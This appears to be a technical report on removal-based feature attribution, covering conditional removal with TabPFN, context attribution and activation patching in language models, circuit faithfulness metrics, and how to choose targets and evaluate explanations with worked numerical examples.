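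### Estimating conditional removal

Marginal removal only needs rows from the dataset, but conditional removal needs values that fit the known ones. An analyst could keep only the rows that match the known values, but there may be none if the features are continuous or numerous. The two main alternatives are to sample from a model of the features' distribution, or to train a regression model that predicts $f(x)$ from the known features alone.

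Separate regression models for each feature set tend to be the most accurate, but even ten features require about a thousand models. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, reduce the computation with TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a training table and new rows as input and predicts the missing column without further training, so the same network can serve as the regression model for every feature set.

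The test used five real datasets and measured the squared difference between the subset prediction and the full model's output, averaged over inputs and feature sets. This equals the negative of the dataset-output target, averaged over feature sets. Exact conditional removal gives the lowest possible value, which is usually above zero because the missing features leave some uncertainty.

| Dataset | Average correlation of continuous features | Marginal removal | Best TabPFN version | Best other method |
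|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous features | 0.89 | 8.679 | 1.135 | 1.169 |
| Abalone, all features | 0.89 | 9.144 | 1.142 | 1.180 |
| Diabetes | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.126 |
| Wine | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.129 | 0.071 |
| Census income | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.026 |

Marginal and conditional removal differ most on the abalone data, which consist largely of strongly correlated measurements of shellfish. The difference isn't negligible on the census data either, although the continuous features there are almost uncorrelated, possibly because the other features are more dependent.

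TabPFN did best on the first three datasets. For the full abalone data it took about 4 minutes, against roughly 12 hours for the previous best method, although the two ran on different kinds of processor. On the wine data, TabPFN closed only about a fifth of the gap between marginal removal and the best method, a larger shortfall than Olsen and Christensen suggest when they describe it as slightly worse on the last two datasets. The model being explained there was a random forest, whose output changes in jumps, and they advise using a tree-based regression to explain such a model.

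TabPFN also performed badly when it received the full training table and had to treat the missing features as blanks. Its pre-training probably included few tables with whole columns missing. Giving it masked examples first helped considerably, for the same reason that a surrogate must be trained on masked inputs.

Gnasso addresses the lack of reliable confidence intervals for global scores under conditional removal. He calls the scores conditional SAGE, but they compare subset predictions with the model's output instead of the label, so they are Shapley effects in this report's terms. His method fits a model of the dependence between features and draws replacement values from it. Averaging $B$ draws and then squaring the error would overstate the loss by the variance of the outputs divided by $B$. He therefore splits the draws in half, computes an error from each half, and multiplies the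 two errors, which removes this bias.

In a simulation with 500 examples and five features, his 95% intervals contained the true score in 91% to 96% of repetitions, depending on the feature. The features were independent, so marginal removal would have given the same true scores. When features are correlated, the fitted model of their dependence also affects the intervals. If that model has the wrong form, more data will narrow the intervals around the wrong value.

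## The same choice in language models: removing text or internal components

The procedure that scores table columns and pixels also works on anything else that can be removed from a model or its input. In a language model, that could be a paragraph of the prompt, an internal component of the network, or a learned internal feature, meaning a direction in the network's internal state that a second network has learned to pick out. Whichever part is removed, the researcher still has to choose what to record.

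A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Ablation is the usual name for removing part of the input or network, or replacing it with a stand-in value, to see what changes.

### Which passage produced the answer

People often give a language model some documents along with a question. Context attribution scores the parts of those documents by how much they contributed to the response. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, formalised the task. Let $R$ be the response that the model gave to the question $Q$ when it had the whole context. For a set $S$ of sentences from the context, the target is

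$$u(S) = \ln p(R \mid S, Q).$$

The program removes sentences from the input but keeps the original response. It feeds the model the remaining input followed by that response, and records the probability of each response token. Sentences are easier to remove than table columns because a language model accepts inputs of different lengths, so the program can just delete them.

This is the prediction target on a logarithmic scale, with the model's own response as the chosen class. Replacing $R$ with a reference answer gives the prediction-loss target, which can lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose someone asks when a museum opened. One sentence in the context gives 1911 as the opening year, another gives 1987 as the year it reopened, and the model answers 1987.

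| Context | Probability of "1987" | Probability of "1911" |
|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Without the reopening sentence | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The reopening sentence scores $\ln(0.60/0.02) = 3.40$ for the answer the model gave and $\ln(0.30/0.90) = -1.10$ for the correct one. The first score shows that the sentence helped produce the model's answer, and the second shows that it made the correct answer less likely. Without a reference answer, only the first score can be computed.

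Cohen-Wang and colleagues also separate contributive attribution, which identifies the text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports it. Nothing in the museum's documents supports an opening in 1987, so a corroborative method might return no text, while a contributive method would return the sentence that the model misread.

ContextCite computes the scores much as LIME does, by fitting a linear model to the log-odds of the response after random deletions, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas removing one sentence at a time would have taken 98. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls it takes to approximate all the one-at-a-time scores with a guarantee, under a stability assumption.

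Other recent work measures slightly different quantities. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a single prompt token by the log ratio of the response's probability with the token to its probability without it. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) averages the log-probability over the response's tokens. It also has the model write a new response without the top-scoring passages and measures how much the meaning differs from the original response.

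*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses only the model's final answers. It removes one part of a prompt, samples new answers, and counts how many differ from the original. For a word problem about a jigsaw puzzle, removing the size of the puzzle and the speed of the two people changed one of five answers, a score of 0.20. This method doesn't require access to probabilities, but five samples can easily miss a small effect. If a deletion lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.99 to 0.90, all five answers will still match it 59% of the time.

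### When the model already knows the answer

A passage can score low because it is irrelevant or because the model can produce the same answer from other information. Suppose a passage raises the probability of the response from 0.05 to 0.95, for a score of 2.94. If the model had also learned the passage's content in training, the probability without the passage might be 0.90, and the score would be only 0.05. The passage and the model's memory would then be redundant, like the pair of features that each scored zero under single-feature removal. Deleting text can't remove what the model learned in training.

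Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* by training three open models on cybersecurity documents. They then asked the models 1,987 multiple-choice questions, with contexts that mixed passages from those documents with passages the models had not trained on. Three of the four attribution methods record the log-probability of the response, and their scores shifted downwards after training. The fourth, which *TokenShapley* (2025) introduced, uses the model's internal states, and its scores changed only slightly.

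The rankings of passages before and after training agreed poorly, at 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of the list. The scores also did not show which passages the model had trained on. The best method classified 52% of passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful, but the low score correctly describes what would happen to this response without the passage. Using it for other purposes is risky. For example, a system that discards low-scoring passages could throw away the evidence that a reader needs to check the answer.

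*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains classifiers to tell whether an answer came from the context or from the model's memory. When either source would have been enough, the classifiers attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. If these attributions are correct, a passage is often the source of an answer even though deleting it would change little.

The choice of target also affects which attribution method looks best. ContextCite came first in all nine main comparisons of how well the scores predict changes in the response's probability. Trinh and colleagues also measured accuracy by counting how many correct answers the top passages restore on their own and how many disappear without them. On that measure, another method, TracLLM, came first in seven of nine comparisons.

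This evidence is weaker than it seems because the two sets of comparisons used different datasets. Also, for one of the three models, nearly all the accuracy figures other than TokenShapley's are multiples of one eighth, so they may be based on very few questions.

### Removing parts of the network

Researchers most often remove attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and the feed-forward blocks between them. Some methods remove single connections, or edges, between components. A circuit is a small set of components or edges that is thought to carry out a particular task. The most studied task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary".

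Most studies remove a component by activation patching. They run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, for example with a name changed, and copy the component's output from one run into the other. Copying from the altered run into the original removes one component from the full set, while copying the other way adds one component to the empty set. As with the redundant features, the two directions can give the same component different scores.

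The usual measures correspond to targets from the earlier sections.

| Recorded quantity | Target | Question about the component |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one answer, or its logit minus a rival's | Prediction | Does it push the model towards this answer? |
| Log-probability of the token that really came next | Prediction-loss, or dataset-loss when averaged over many texts | Does it help the model predict the text? |
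| Minus the KL divergence of the ablated model's output from the full model's | Output-loss, or dataset-output when averaged | Does the model need it to produce its usual output? |

The logit difference, the second measure in the first row, is the most common measure for tasks with two competing answers. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still calls a version of it canonical. Researchers usually know which answer is correct, so a positive effect also means the component shifts the prediction towards the correct answer.

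That isn't much use for studying mistakes, so *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses the model's own answers. It gives a model prompts such as "44 + 22 =" and "44 - 22 =", records the model's answers, right or wrong, and looks for the units responsible for the model's preference for the first answer over the second.

### A head that boosts every name

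The logit difference ignores anything that affects both answers equally. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of an attention head that raises the logits of all names. If the head adds 2 to the logit of each name, the difference between any two names' logits stays the same.

| Next token | Logit with the head | Probability with the head | Logit without it | Probability without it |
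|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 3 | 0.787 | 1 | 0.468 |
| John | 1 | 0.107 | −1 | 0.063 |
| the | 1 | 0.107 | 1 | 0.468 |

The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 2 in both cases, so the head scores zero. Yet without it, "the" becomes as likely as "Mary". The other measures all register the change:

- The probability of "Mary" gives the head a score of 0.32.
- The log-probability of the true next token gives 0.52 if the text continues with "Mary" and −1.48 if it continues with "the".
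- The divergence from the full model's output gives 0.31.

Zhang and Nanda consider the zero an advantage, because a head that boosts every name doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John. The zero would mislead someone who wants to know why the model produced a name at all.

Divergence has the opposite weakness, because it also responds to output changes unrelated to the task. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) used it to look for components that carry a particular cue from the prompt. The top 24 components recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect as random ones. But on a separate set of examples, the ratio was 1.85 and the effect was 0.57 standard deviations, both below the threshold of 2 set in advance. The paper warns that a measure sensitive to general importance can single out a few components whether or not any of them carries the cue.

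Rounding errors can also affect divergence scores. Divergence can't be negative, but *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) finds that standard software gives some edges negative scores, because most edges barely change the output. The errors affect scores below about one millionth, so they hardly change the ranking of the highest-scoring edges, but they can change which low-scoring edges pass a threshold.

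### How the measure changed which heads appeared

Zhang and Nanda compared the measures on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using the task with two names. Earlier research had found two heads that noticeably lower the model's performance on this task. Zhang and Nanda changed the repeated name in each prompt, then restored one head at a time to its original output. They counted a head as detected if its average effect over 500 prompts was at least two standard deviations from the mean for all heads.

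The logit difference and the divergence both detected the two harmful heads, but probability missed one. In the altered prompts, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. The threshold for detection was −0.027, and the missed head scored −0.022. With three unrelated names in the altered prompts, the correct name's probability fell to 0.0005, and probability missed both heads, while the logit difference still detected them.

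The choice of measure also affected where a larger model, GPT-2 XL, seemed to process facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Zhang and Nanda restored feed-forward blocks at different tokens of the subject's name. The total effect at the last token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. They recommend the logit difference, consider divergence reasonable, and generally advise against probability.

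### Whether a circuit behaves like the whole model

To test a circuit, researchers remove everything outside it and measure how much of the full model's behaviour remains, which they call faithfulness. The circuit in GPT-2 small that handles the two-name task kept 87% of the logit difference in the original study.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested one circuit's faithfulness in several reasonable ways and got scores from below 0% to above 100%. The score rose when they removed edges instead of whole components, and fell when they removed components at every token position instead of only at the positions where the circuit didn't use them.

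The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.05 and 2, so the circuit recovers 98% of the average difference. If we instead compute recovery for each prompt, we get 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. In the real data, some individual prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

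Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extreme scores are mostly harmless because they tend to occur where the full model's logit or probability difference is small. That would explain the 1,000% in the example. But the circuit is off by about one unit on each prompt, too low on the first and too high on the second, and the reassuring 98% doesn't show either error.

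Miller and colleagues also show that the correct circuit depends on the removal rule. They used tiny networks built to run a known program. In one network, an edge carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its signal with the signal from another input changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros breaks the program. Earlier work had marked three circuit-finding algorithms as imperfect because it compared their results with the circuit for zeros, although the algorithms used signals from other inputs. All three were perfect when compared with the circuit for signals from other inputs.

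### Two scores in place of one

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, point out that researchers had used faithfulness for two different purposes. Some wanted the components that help the model do a task, and others wanted every component that affects its behaviour, for better or worse. The benchmark starts from one ratio,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

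where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full network and $\varnothing$ the network with every component ablated. It then computes two scores across circuits of many sizes:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of $f$, and higher is better.
- The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the average distance of $f$ from 1, and 0 is best.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, the empty circuit has 0, and a circuit without the harmful heads has 6. The circuit without the harmful heads then has an $f$ of 1.5, which is good for CPR and bad for CMD. Adding those heads back would bring $f$ to 1, which is worse for CPR and better for CMD. CPR therefore resembles the targets that reward correct answers, and CMD resembles those that reward a match with the model. But CMD compares only the logit difference, so a circuit could omit the head that boosts every name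 and still get a perfect CMD.

The two scores can differ widely. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for a fast approximate method on the two-name task in the model Gemma 2. These scores must describe different circuits, because an average $f$ of 3.20 implies a distance of at least 2.20 from 1. Depending on how edges are selected, the same method can produce circuits that favour the right name far more strongly than the full model does, or circuits that behave almost exactly like the full model.

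In the competition that Arad and colleagues describe, the entry that did best on CPR combined four existing methods, and a different entry did best on CMD. *MIB* is still used, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD for its own method.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding harmful components. These components have large scores, so they are added to the circuit early and lower $f$ before enough helpful ones have been added. This is a fair complaint about small circuits, but a circuit that left out the harmful components altogether would poorly describe a model that uses them.

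### Effects that cancel across prompts

Most studies average a component's score over many prompts. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 2 when Mary's name comes first and lowers it by 2 when John's does. If the two orders are equally common, its average score is zero, the same as for a head that does nothing. Averaging absolute scores instead gives 2. Divergence from the full model's output can't cancel this way because it is never negative, but it doesn't show the direction of the effect on either kind of prompt.

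Cancellation can also happen within a prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that a component can have scores of opposite sign at different token positions, so their sum can be close to zero. Taking absolute values before adding prevents this but discards the sign of each score.

Some recent methods drop components with inconsistent signs by design. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) recomputes the average scores on resampled sets of prompts and keeps the edges whose sign stays the same. This method had the strongest CMD in the competition. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) rephrases one fact in several ways and discards internal features that move in opposite directions. Both filters remove noise, but they would also remove the head that responds to the order of the names.

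Grouping the prompts before averaging would keep that head. Wu and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 small for individual prompts from a subject-verb agreement task. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, and the groups shared almost no edges, so averaging over all the templates would mix the two.

However, circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a task that required copying a token from earlier in the prompt, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different edges, but those found for rare tokens also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most token-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To find out whether a model uses different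 mechanisms for two groups of prompts, researchers should therefore test each group's circuit on the other group's prompts.

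## Choosing the target for a question and checking the scores

People often pick an attribution method before deciding what they want to know. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which practitioners chose methods mostly by superficial criteria, such as the year of publication or whether the output matched their intuition. People who choose a method because its output matches their intuition are unlikely to discover from it that their intuition is wrong.

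Reyero Lobo and colleagues recommend defining the theoretical quantity first, then deciding how to estimate it, and then working out the statistical guarantees. For removal-based scores, the choices can go in this order:

1. Write the question as a full sentence, including any comparison it makes. "Why did the model refuse her?" usually means "why did it refuse her when it accepted others?"
2. Decide whether the question is about one case or a population.
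3. Decide whether it is about what the model does or how well the model does it.
4. If it is about how well, check that labels exist, arrive in time and are reliable.
5. Choose the removal rule. Marginal removal suits questions about changing the numbers that enter the model. Conditional removal suits questions about what the known values reveal, and retraining suits questions about which model to build.
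6. Choose the summary. Single-feature removal fits a feature that would go missing while the others stay. Adding a feature to the empty set fits a feature that would be the only information available. The Shapley value fits a total that someone wants to divide among the features.

Steps 2 to 4 narrow the choice of target to one or two:

| | What the model does | How well it does it |
|---|---|---|
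| One case | Prediction target, or output-loss target to find features that reproduce the output | Prediction-loss target, or expected-loss target to average over possible labels |
| A population | Dataset-output target | Dataset-loss target |

If a question needs labels and there are none, you can still compute scores for a target that doesn't need them, but they will be answers to a different question.

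### A refused applicant and a misread scan

To explain to an applicant why a lender's model refused her, the attribution needs to target the model's prediction for her, with accepted applicants as the reference. A ranking of features across all applicants, which the lender may already have, can give the wrong reason for her refusal.

Suppose income either adds 2 points to a credit score or subtracts 2, with equal chance, and a recent bankruptcy subtracts 5 points but affects only 1% of applicants. If the two are independent, income explains about 16 times as much of the variance in the scores as bankruptcy. But for an applicant with a high income and a recent bankruptcy, income contributes +2 points and bankruptcy −4.95, relative to the average applicant. A rejection letter that chose its main reason by share of variance would name income, even though income raised her score.

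For a scan that the model misread, the target is the prediction loss, measured against a confirmed diagnosis. It is tempting to explain the class that the model predicted. Suppose the patient has a tumour, the model answers "pneumonia", and one region of the scan changes the probabilities as follows:

| | Pneumonia | Tumour | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the region | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| With the region | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

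The region raised the probability of the correct answer, the tumour, from 0.2 to 0.3, so its prediction-loss score is $\ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41$. Hiding it would make the model less likely to predict the tumour, even though its score of +0.3 for "pneumonia" makes it look like the cause of the mistake.

If the question is instead why the model preferred pneumonia to a tumour, the quantity to record is the logarithm of the ratio of pneumonia's probability to the tumour's. The region raises this value from 0.41 to 0.69, so it contributed to that preference even though it reduced the loss. "Why did the model misread this scan?" can mean either question, so it is better to write out the intended one in full.

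The label also needs checking. A biopsy might confirm it. If the only labels are the opinions of radiologists who disagree, the expected-loss target can average over those opinions, but the scores then measure agreement with the radiologists, who may all be wrong.

### A broken input and a protected attribute

To find which input broke after deployment, one can plot prediction-loss scores over time, as in the hospital study, or compare dataset-loss scores before and after the change. Dataset-output scores, such as Shapley effects, are available immediately but can miss the fault. When the faulty sensor in the running example reverses the sign of $x_1$, the SAGE score of $X_1$ falls to −12, but its Shapley effect stays at 4 because the model's output varies as much with the wrong values as with the right ones.

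Whether a model relies on a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, is a question about its output, so the dataset-output target is the one to use. A dataset-loss score can be zero even when the model relies heavily on the attribute. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by two units in their average recorded outcome, and the model predicts a gap of four units. If group membership is independent of the other features, this is the earlier case of a feature with double the right weight, so the attribute's Shapley effect is 4 but its SAGE score is zero. An auditor who took that zero to mean that the model doesn't use the attribute would approve a model that doubles the difference between the groups.

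The choice between marginal and conditional removal depends on what reliance means. Marginal removal tests whether the model uses the recorded attribute itself, while conditional removal also detects the use of stand-ins for it, such as the neighbourhood in the earlier lending example.

The choice of summary matters here too. If the neighbourhood reveals nothing except ethnicity, the conditional Shapley value splits the credit equally between the two features. Adding ethnicity alone to the empty set gives it the whole output variance, which better describes how much the outputs differ between ethnic groups. But adding one feature alone can miss interactions. A model that favours women at one branch and men at another by the same amount would show no overall difference between the sexes, so an auditor should also remove sex from the full set.

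### Measurements that could go

A clinic that wants to order fewer blood tests should ask how well the best model would do without the tests it drops. It should use the dataset-loss target with retraining, and summarize each feature's influence by removing that feature alone. Keeping the features with the highest Shapley values is also common, but it can select the wrong ones.

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, use simple games to show how this happens. In their taxicab game, three passengers who live along one road share a cab, and the fares to their homes are 3, 7 and 10. Their Shapley values, which are their shares of the total fare, are 1, 3 and 6. If the passengers were features, the third alone would achieve the full 10 points, and the other two would add nothing to it. They still get positive scores because the Shapley value also counts what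 they add to sets that leave the third feature out.

In their secret-holder game, the scores are 2, 4 and 4. These scores can arise if the second and third features are redundant, so that either one earns 7 points alone and both together still earn 7, while the first earns nothing alone but adds 3 points to either of them. Keeping the two highest-scoring features would then earn 7 points, but replacing one of them with the lowest-scoring feature would raise the total to 10.

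Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, prove the stronger result that a feature outside the Markov boundary can have a higher Shapley value than all the features in it combined. The Markov boundary is the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant for predicting the label.

For example, suppose features A and B are independent, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is their product. A third feature, C, is an imperfect copy of the label and explains 90% of the label's variance.

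| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained alone | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Single-feature removal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

A and B together predict the label perfectly, so C is unnecessary. Selecting the two features with the highest Shapley values would keep C and either A or B, a pair that explains only 90% of the variance. Single-feature removal correctly identifies C as the one to drop.

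Because two redundant tests would both score zero, the clinic should drop only one test at a time, then retrain and recompute the scores.

Fryer and colleagues also ran simulations in which a redundant feature outranked the features the best model needs, both when they divided explained variance among the features and when they used mean absolute SHAP values. SAGE ranked the features correctly in two of their three experiments. But a correct ranking doesn't determine how many features to keep. In Reyero Lobo and colleagues' example, where A alone determines the label, SAGE ranks A above B but still gives B a positive score. They warn that just keeping the highest-ranked features doesn't control the rate of wrong selections.

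Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, question why a feature's importance should depend on every possible submodel. The objection is strong here because the clinic will use only one set of tests. It is weaker when the available features vary, for example if different hospitals run different tests.

### What the data say about the world

Researchers who use a model to learn about a disease or an economy need the dataset-loss target, because the loss compares predictions with actual outcomes. Mean absolute SHAP values describe the model, including any noise it has learned, so a researcher who relies on them could mistake a passenger's ID for a cause of survival.

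Even with the right target, the question needs to be more specific. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor who has measurements of several biomarkers and could ask any of the three questions below. They stress that the doctor cannot use a single score to answer more than one of these questions.

| Question | Suitable score | When a non-zero score implies an association |
|---|---|---|
| Is this biomarker associated with the disease? | Performance of a model trained on it alone | If that model is optimal |
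| Does it add anything to all the others? | LOCO | If both models are optimal |
| Does it add anything to all the others? | Conditional permutation importance | For any model |
| Does it add anything to a chosen group? | Performance of models trained on the group with and without it | If both models are optimal |

Conditional permutation importance replaces a feature with values that are likely given all the other features. If the feature adds no information about the label beyond what the others provide, the replacement leaves the joint distribution of the features and the label unchanged, so the loss doesn't change on average, even if the model is bad. As with conditional removal, drawing such values is difficult.

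Ordinary permutation importance lacks this protection. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, $X_1$ and $X_2$ were almost identical and unrelated to the label, but a linear model still learned the expression $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. Its two terms nearly cancelled in the original data, and the model explained 99.7% of the label's variance on new data. Shuffling either feature broke the cancellation, so both appeared important. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that permutation scores reflect real associations with the label.

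The same simulation shows that LOCO can give a low score to a feature the label depends on if another feature nearly copies it. The label was $X_4 + X_5 + X_4X_5$ plus noise, and $X_3$ was a close copy of $X_4$. With optimal models, the LOCO score would be about 0.02 for $X_4$ and 2.01 for $X_5$. By Ewald and colleagues' own definition, $X_4$ still adds information once all the other features are known, because $X_3$ isn't an exact copy, though they write that only $X_5$ does.

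Verdinelli and Wasserman call this kind of effect correlation distortion, and argue that both LOCO and Shapley values suffer from it. They propose scores that ignore the correlation between a feature and the others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that ignoring it isn't always desirable. For example, the number of rooms and the floor area of a house carry overlapping information about its price. A researcher measuring each feature's unique contribution would want that overlap to lower the scores, but one who wants to know whether each feature is a useful predictor would not.

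Ewald and colleagues also compare two scores on real data, using a random forest that predicts daily bike rentals. Permutation importance and LOCO both rank temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data in the top six, but in different orders. The year is in the top six only for permutation importance. This makes sense because the number of days already determines the year, so a model retrained without the year can still get that information, while shuffling the year makes the existing forest's predictions worse.

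A score of zero is also weak evidence that there is no association. Under squared error, a feature that changes only the spread of the outcomes gets a score of zero, because the best prediction is the average, which the feature doesn't change. With cross entropy, zero scores can rule out an association only if the model is optimal, and Ewald and colleagues concede that it is virtually impossible to be sure that a model is optimal. A partial remedy is to compute the scores for many models that perform about equally well and report the range. A feature that matters in only some of those models may be replaceable.

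None of these scores shows what would happen if someone intervened. Symptoms are associated with a disease and help to predict it, but treating them doesn't cure it. For questions about interventions, researchers need experiments or knowledge of the causes.

### What to state alongside a score

A score is hard to interpret if its author reports only the name of the method. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use local attributions. It asks researchers to state their assumptions, which the survey groups into five choices:

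- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent;
- the reference with which the method compares the input;
- the path from the reference to the input, for methods that add up the model's gradients along one;
- the distribution of altered inputs, for methods such as LIME;
- the conservation rule, for methods that pass the output backwards through a network and divide it up at each layer.

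Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of two references for Integrated Gradients, a path-based method. For the same model and input, changing the reference from zeros to the average input could reverse the sign of most features' scores. They regard this as a fault only if researchers fail to state which reference they used, or claim that their scores are the only correct ones.

The checklist covers explanations of predictions, so other targets need more detail. A report of loss-based scores should state the loss function, the source of the labels, whether the data were used in training, and whether the predictions were averaged before the loss was computed. Scores estimated by sampling also need a margin of error. A complete description can be short: "Shapley values for the log-odds of default, with marginal removal over 500 applicants who repaid, and a standard error below 0.01."

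### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers often evaluate explanations by removing features again. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring features first and measures how quickly the output changes. The original insertion test starts from an uninformative input, such as a blurred image, and adds the highest-scoring features first. Each test needs its own target, which is the quantity it records, and its own removal rule, which determines how missing features are filled in.

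Which explanation scores better on a test can depend on the test's target. In the running example at $(1, 1)$ with the label 1, the prediction scores are 2 for $X_1$ and 1 for $X_2$, so removing the feature with the highest score first means starting with $X_1$. The prediction-loss scores are −2 for $X_1$ and −1 for $X_2$, so the same rule means starting with $X_2$.

| Feature removed first | Output before and after | Squared error before and after |
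|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 3, then 1 | 4, then 0 |
| $X_2$ | 3, then 2 | 4, then 1 |

Each explanation is best at predicting the quantity it explains. The explanation of the prediction therefore scores best when the test gives higher scores for a faster fall in the output, and the explanation of the loss scores best when the test gives higher scores for a higher error after deletion.

The removal rule can have just as large an effect. Covert and colleagues tested their explanations of a digit classifier's loss on 100 MNIST digits by removing pixels step by step and averaging the loss. For deletion, they removed the highest-scoring pixels first, so a higher loss is better because it shows that the network needed those pixels. For insertion, they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, so a lower loss is better. They compared Shapley values based on setting missing pixels to zero with Shapley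 values based on a surrogate network, and ran the test with three ways of handling removed pixels.

| Removed pixels in the test | Deletion: zeros | Deletion: surrogate | Insertion: zeros | Insertion: surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 10.286 | 4.443 | 0.134 | 0.347 |
| Handled by a surrogate | 0.466 | 3.151 | 0.100 | 0.014 |
| Handled by a new model trained with missing pixels | 0.690 | 3.728 | 0.054 | 0.015 |

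Each explanation scored better when the test removed pixels the same way the explanation did, so neither result can establish which explanation is right. When the test set removed pixels to zero, the deletion scores were 10.286 and 4.443, which favored the explanation that used zeros. When a surrogate handled the removal, the order reversed, with scores of 0.466 and 3.151.

The size of the losses also shows that the tests can mislead the network as well as remove information. A classifier that gave all ten digits the same probability would have a loss of 2.30, so an average of 10.286 means the network was often confidently wrong. Erasing certain strokes can turn one digit into another. This can happen with a surrogate too, because it trains on images with randomly hidden pixels, while the test hides pixels that support the correct answer.

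The test in the last row still favours the surrogate, even though no explanation in the comparison used that row's model. This is because a model trained with missing pixels also approximates conditional removal. Covert and colleagues add that the test measures how much information the pixels contain, not whether the explanation is faithful to the original network.

Such tests are more informative when the explanations share a target and a removal rule. Among the explanations that used a surrogate, Shapley values scored 3.151 on deletion when the test also used a surrogate, compared with 0.426 for removing one pixel at a time. This is good evidence that Shapley values ranked the pixels better for deletion. However, they have an advantage because they average over sets of every size, and the test removes from a few pixels to nearly all of them.

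### Retraining and planted answers

Removing features can produce inputs unlike any the model has seen, and the model's output may change for that reason alone. Retraining tests avoid this problem. One of them, ROAR, removes the highest-scoring features from all the data, trains a new model, and checks whether accuracy falls further than after removing random features. Sarpong and Commey consider it one of the more defensible tests, although it takes a lot of computation.

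It is a poor test of what a particular model uses, though. In the earlier example with two identical features, the model uses only $X_1$, and marginal removal correctly gives $X_1$ all the credit. If we remove $X_1$ and retrain, the new model uses $X_2$ instead and does just as well, so the test would count against a correct explanation.

Retraining is better for selecting features. Covert and colleagues explained the dataset loss of a logistic regression that identified tumour type, using data on 510 breast cancer patients and 100 randomly selected genes. For each explanation, they trained new models on the top gene, the top two, and so on up to the top 20, and averaged their losses.

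Shapley values with a surrogate, which are close to SAGE, did best overall. Averaging performance over all sets containing a gene did about as well. Scoring each gene alone did poorly, possibly because it ignores interactions. Filling in missing genes with uniformly drawn values also did poorly, and did so consistently.

This shows that Shapley rankings can be useful for choosing features, despite the counterexamples. It doesn't show that they identified the best 20 genes, because the comparison covered only sets selected using the explanations. It also doesn't show which genes the original model relied on or which ones influence the disease. The results come from one small dataset and one random selection of genes. ESR1, which has a documented link to breast cancer, ranked first in most of the explanations, but Covert and colleagues chose not to grade the methods on such links because the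 literature is too ambiguous.

Other tests can detect plainly broken explanations. Replacing a network's weights with random numbers should substantially change explanations of its output. According to Sarpong and Commey, guided backpropagation, which produces heatmaps from gradients, fails this test. Passing it shows only that the explanation depends on the model. Comparing heatmaps with regions people have marked is also unreliable, because the model may use something outside those regions.

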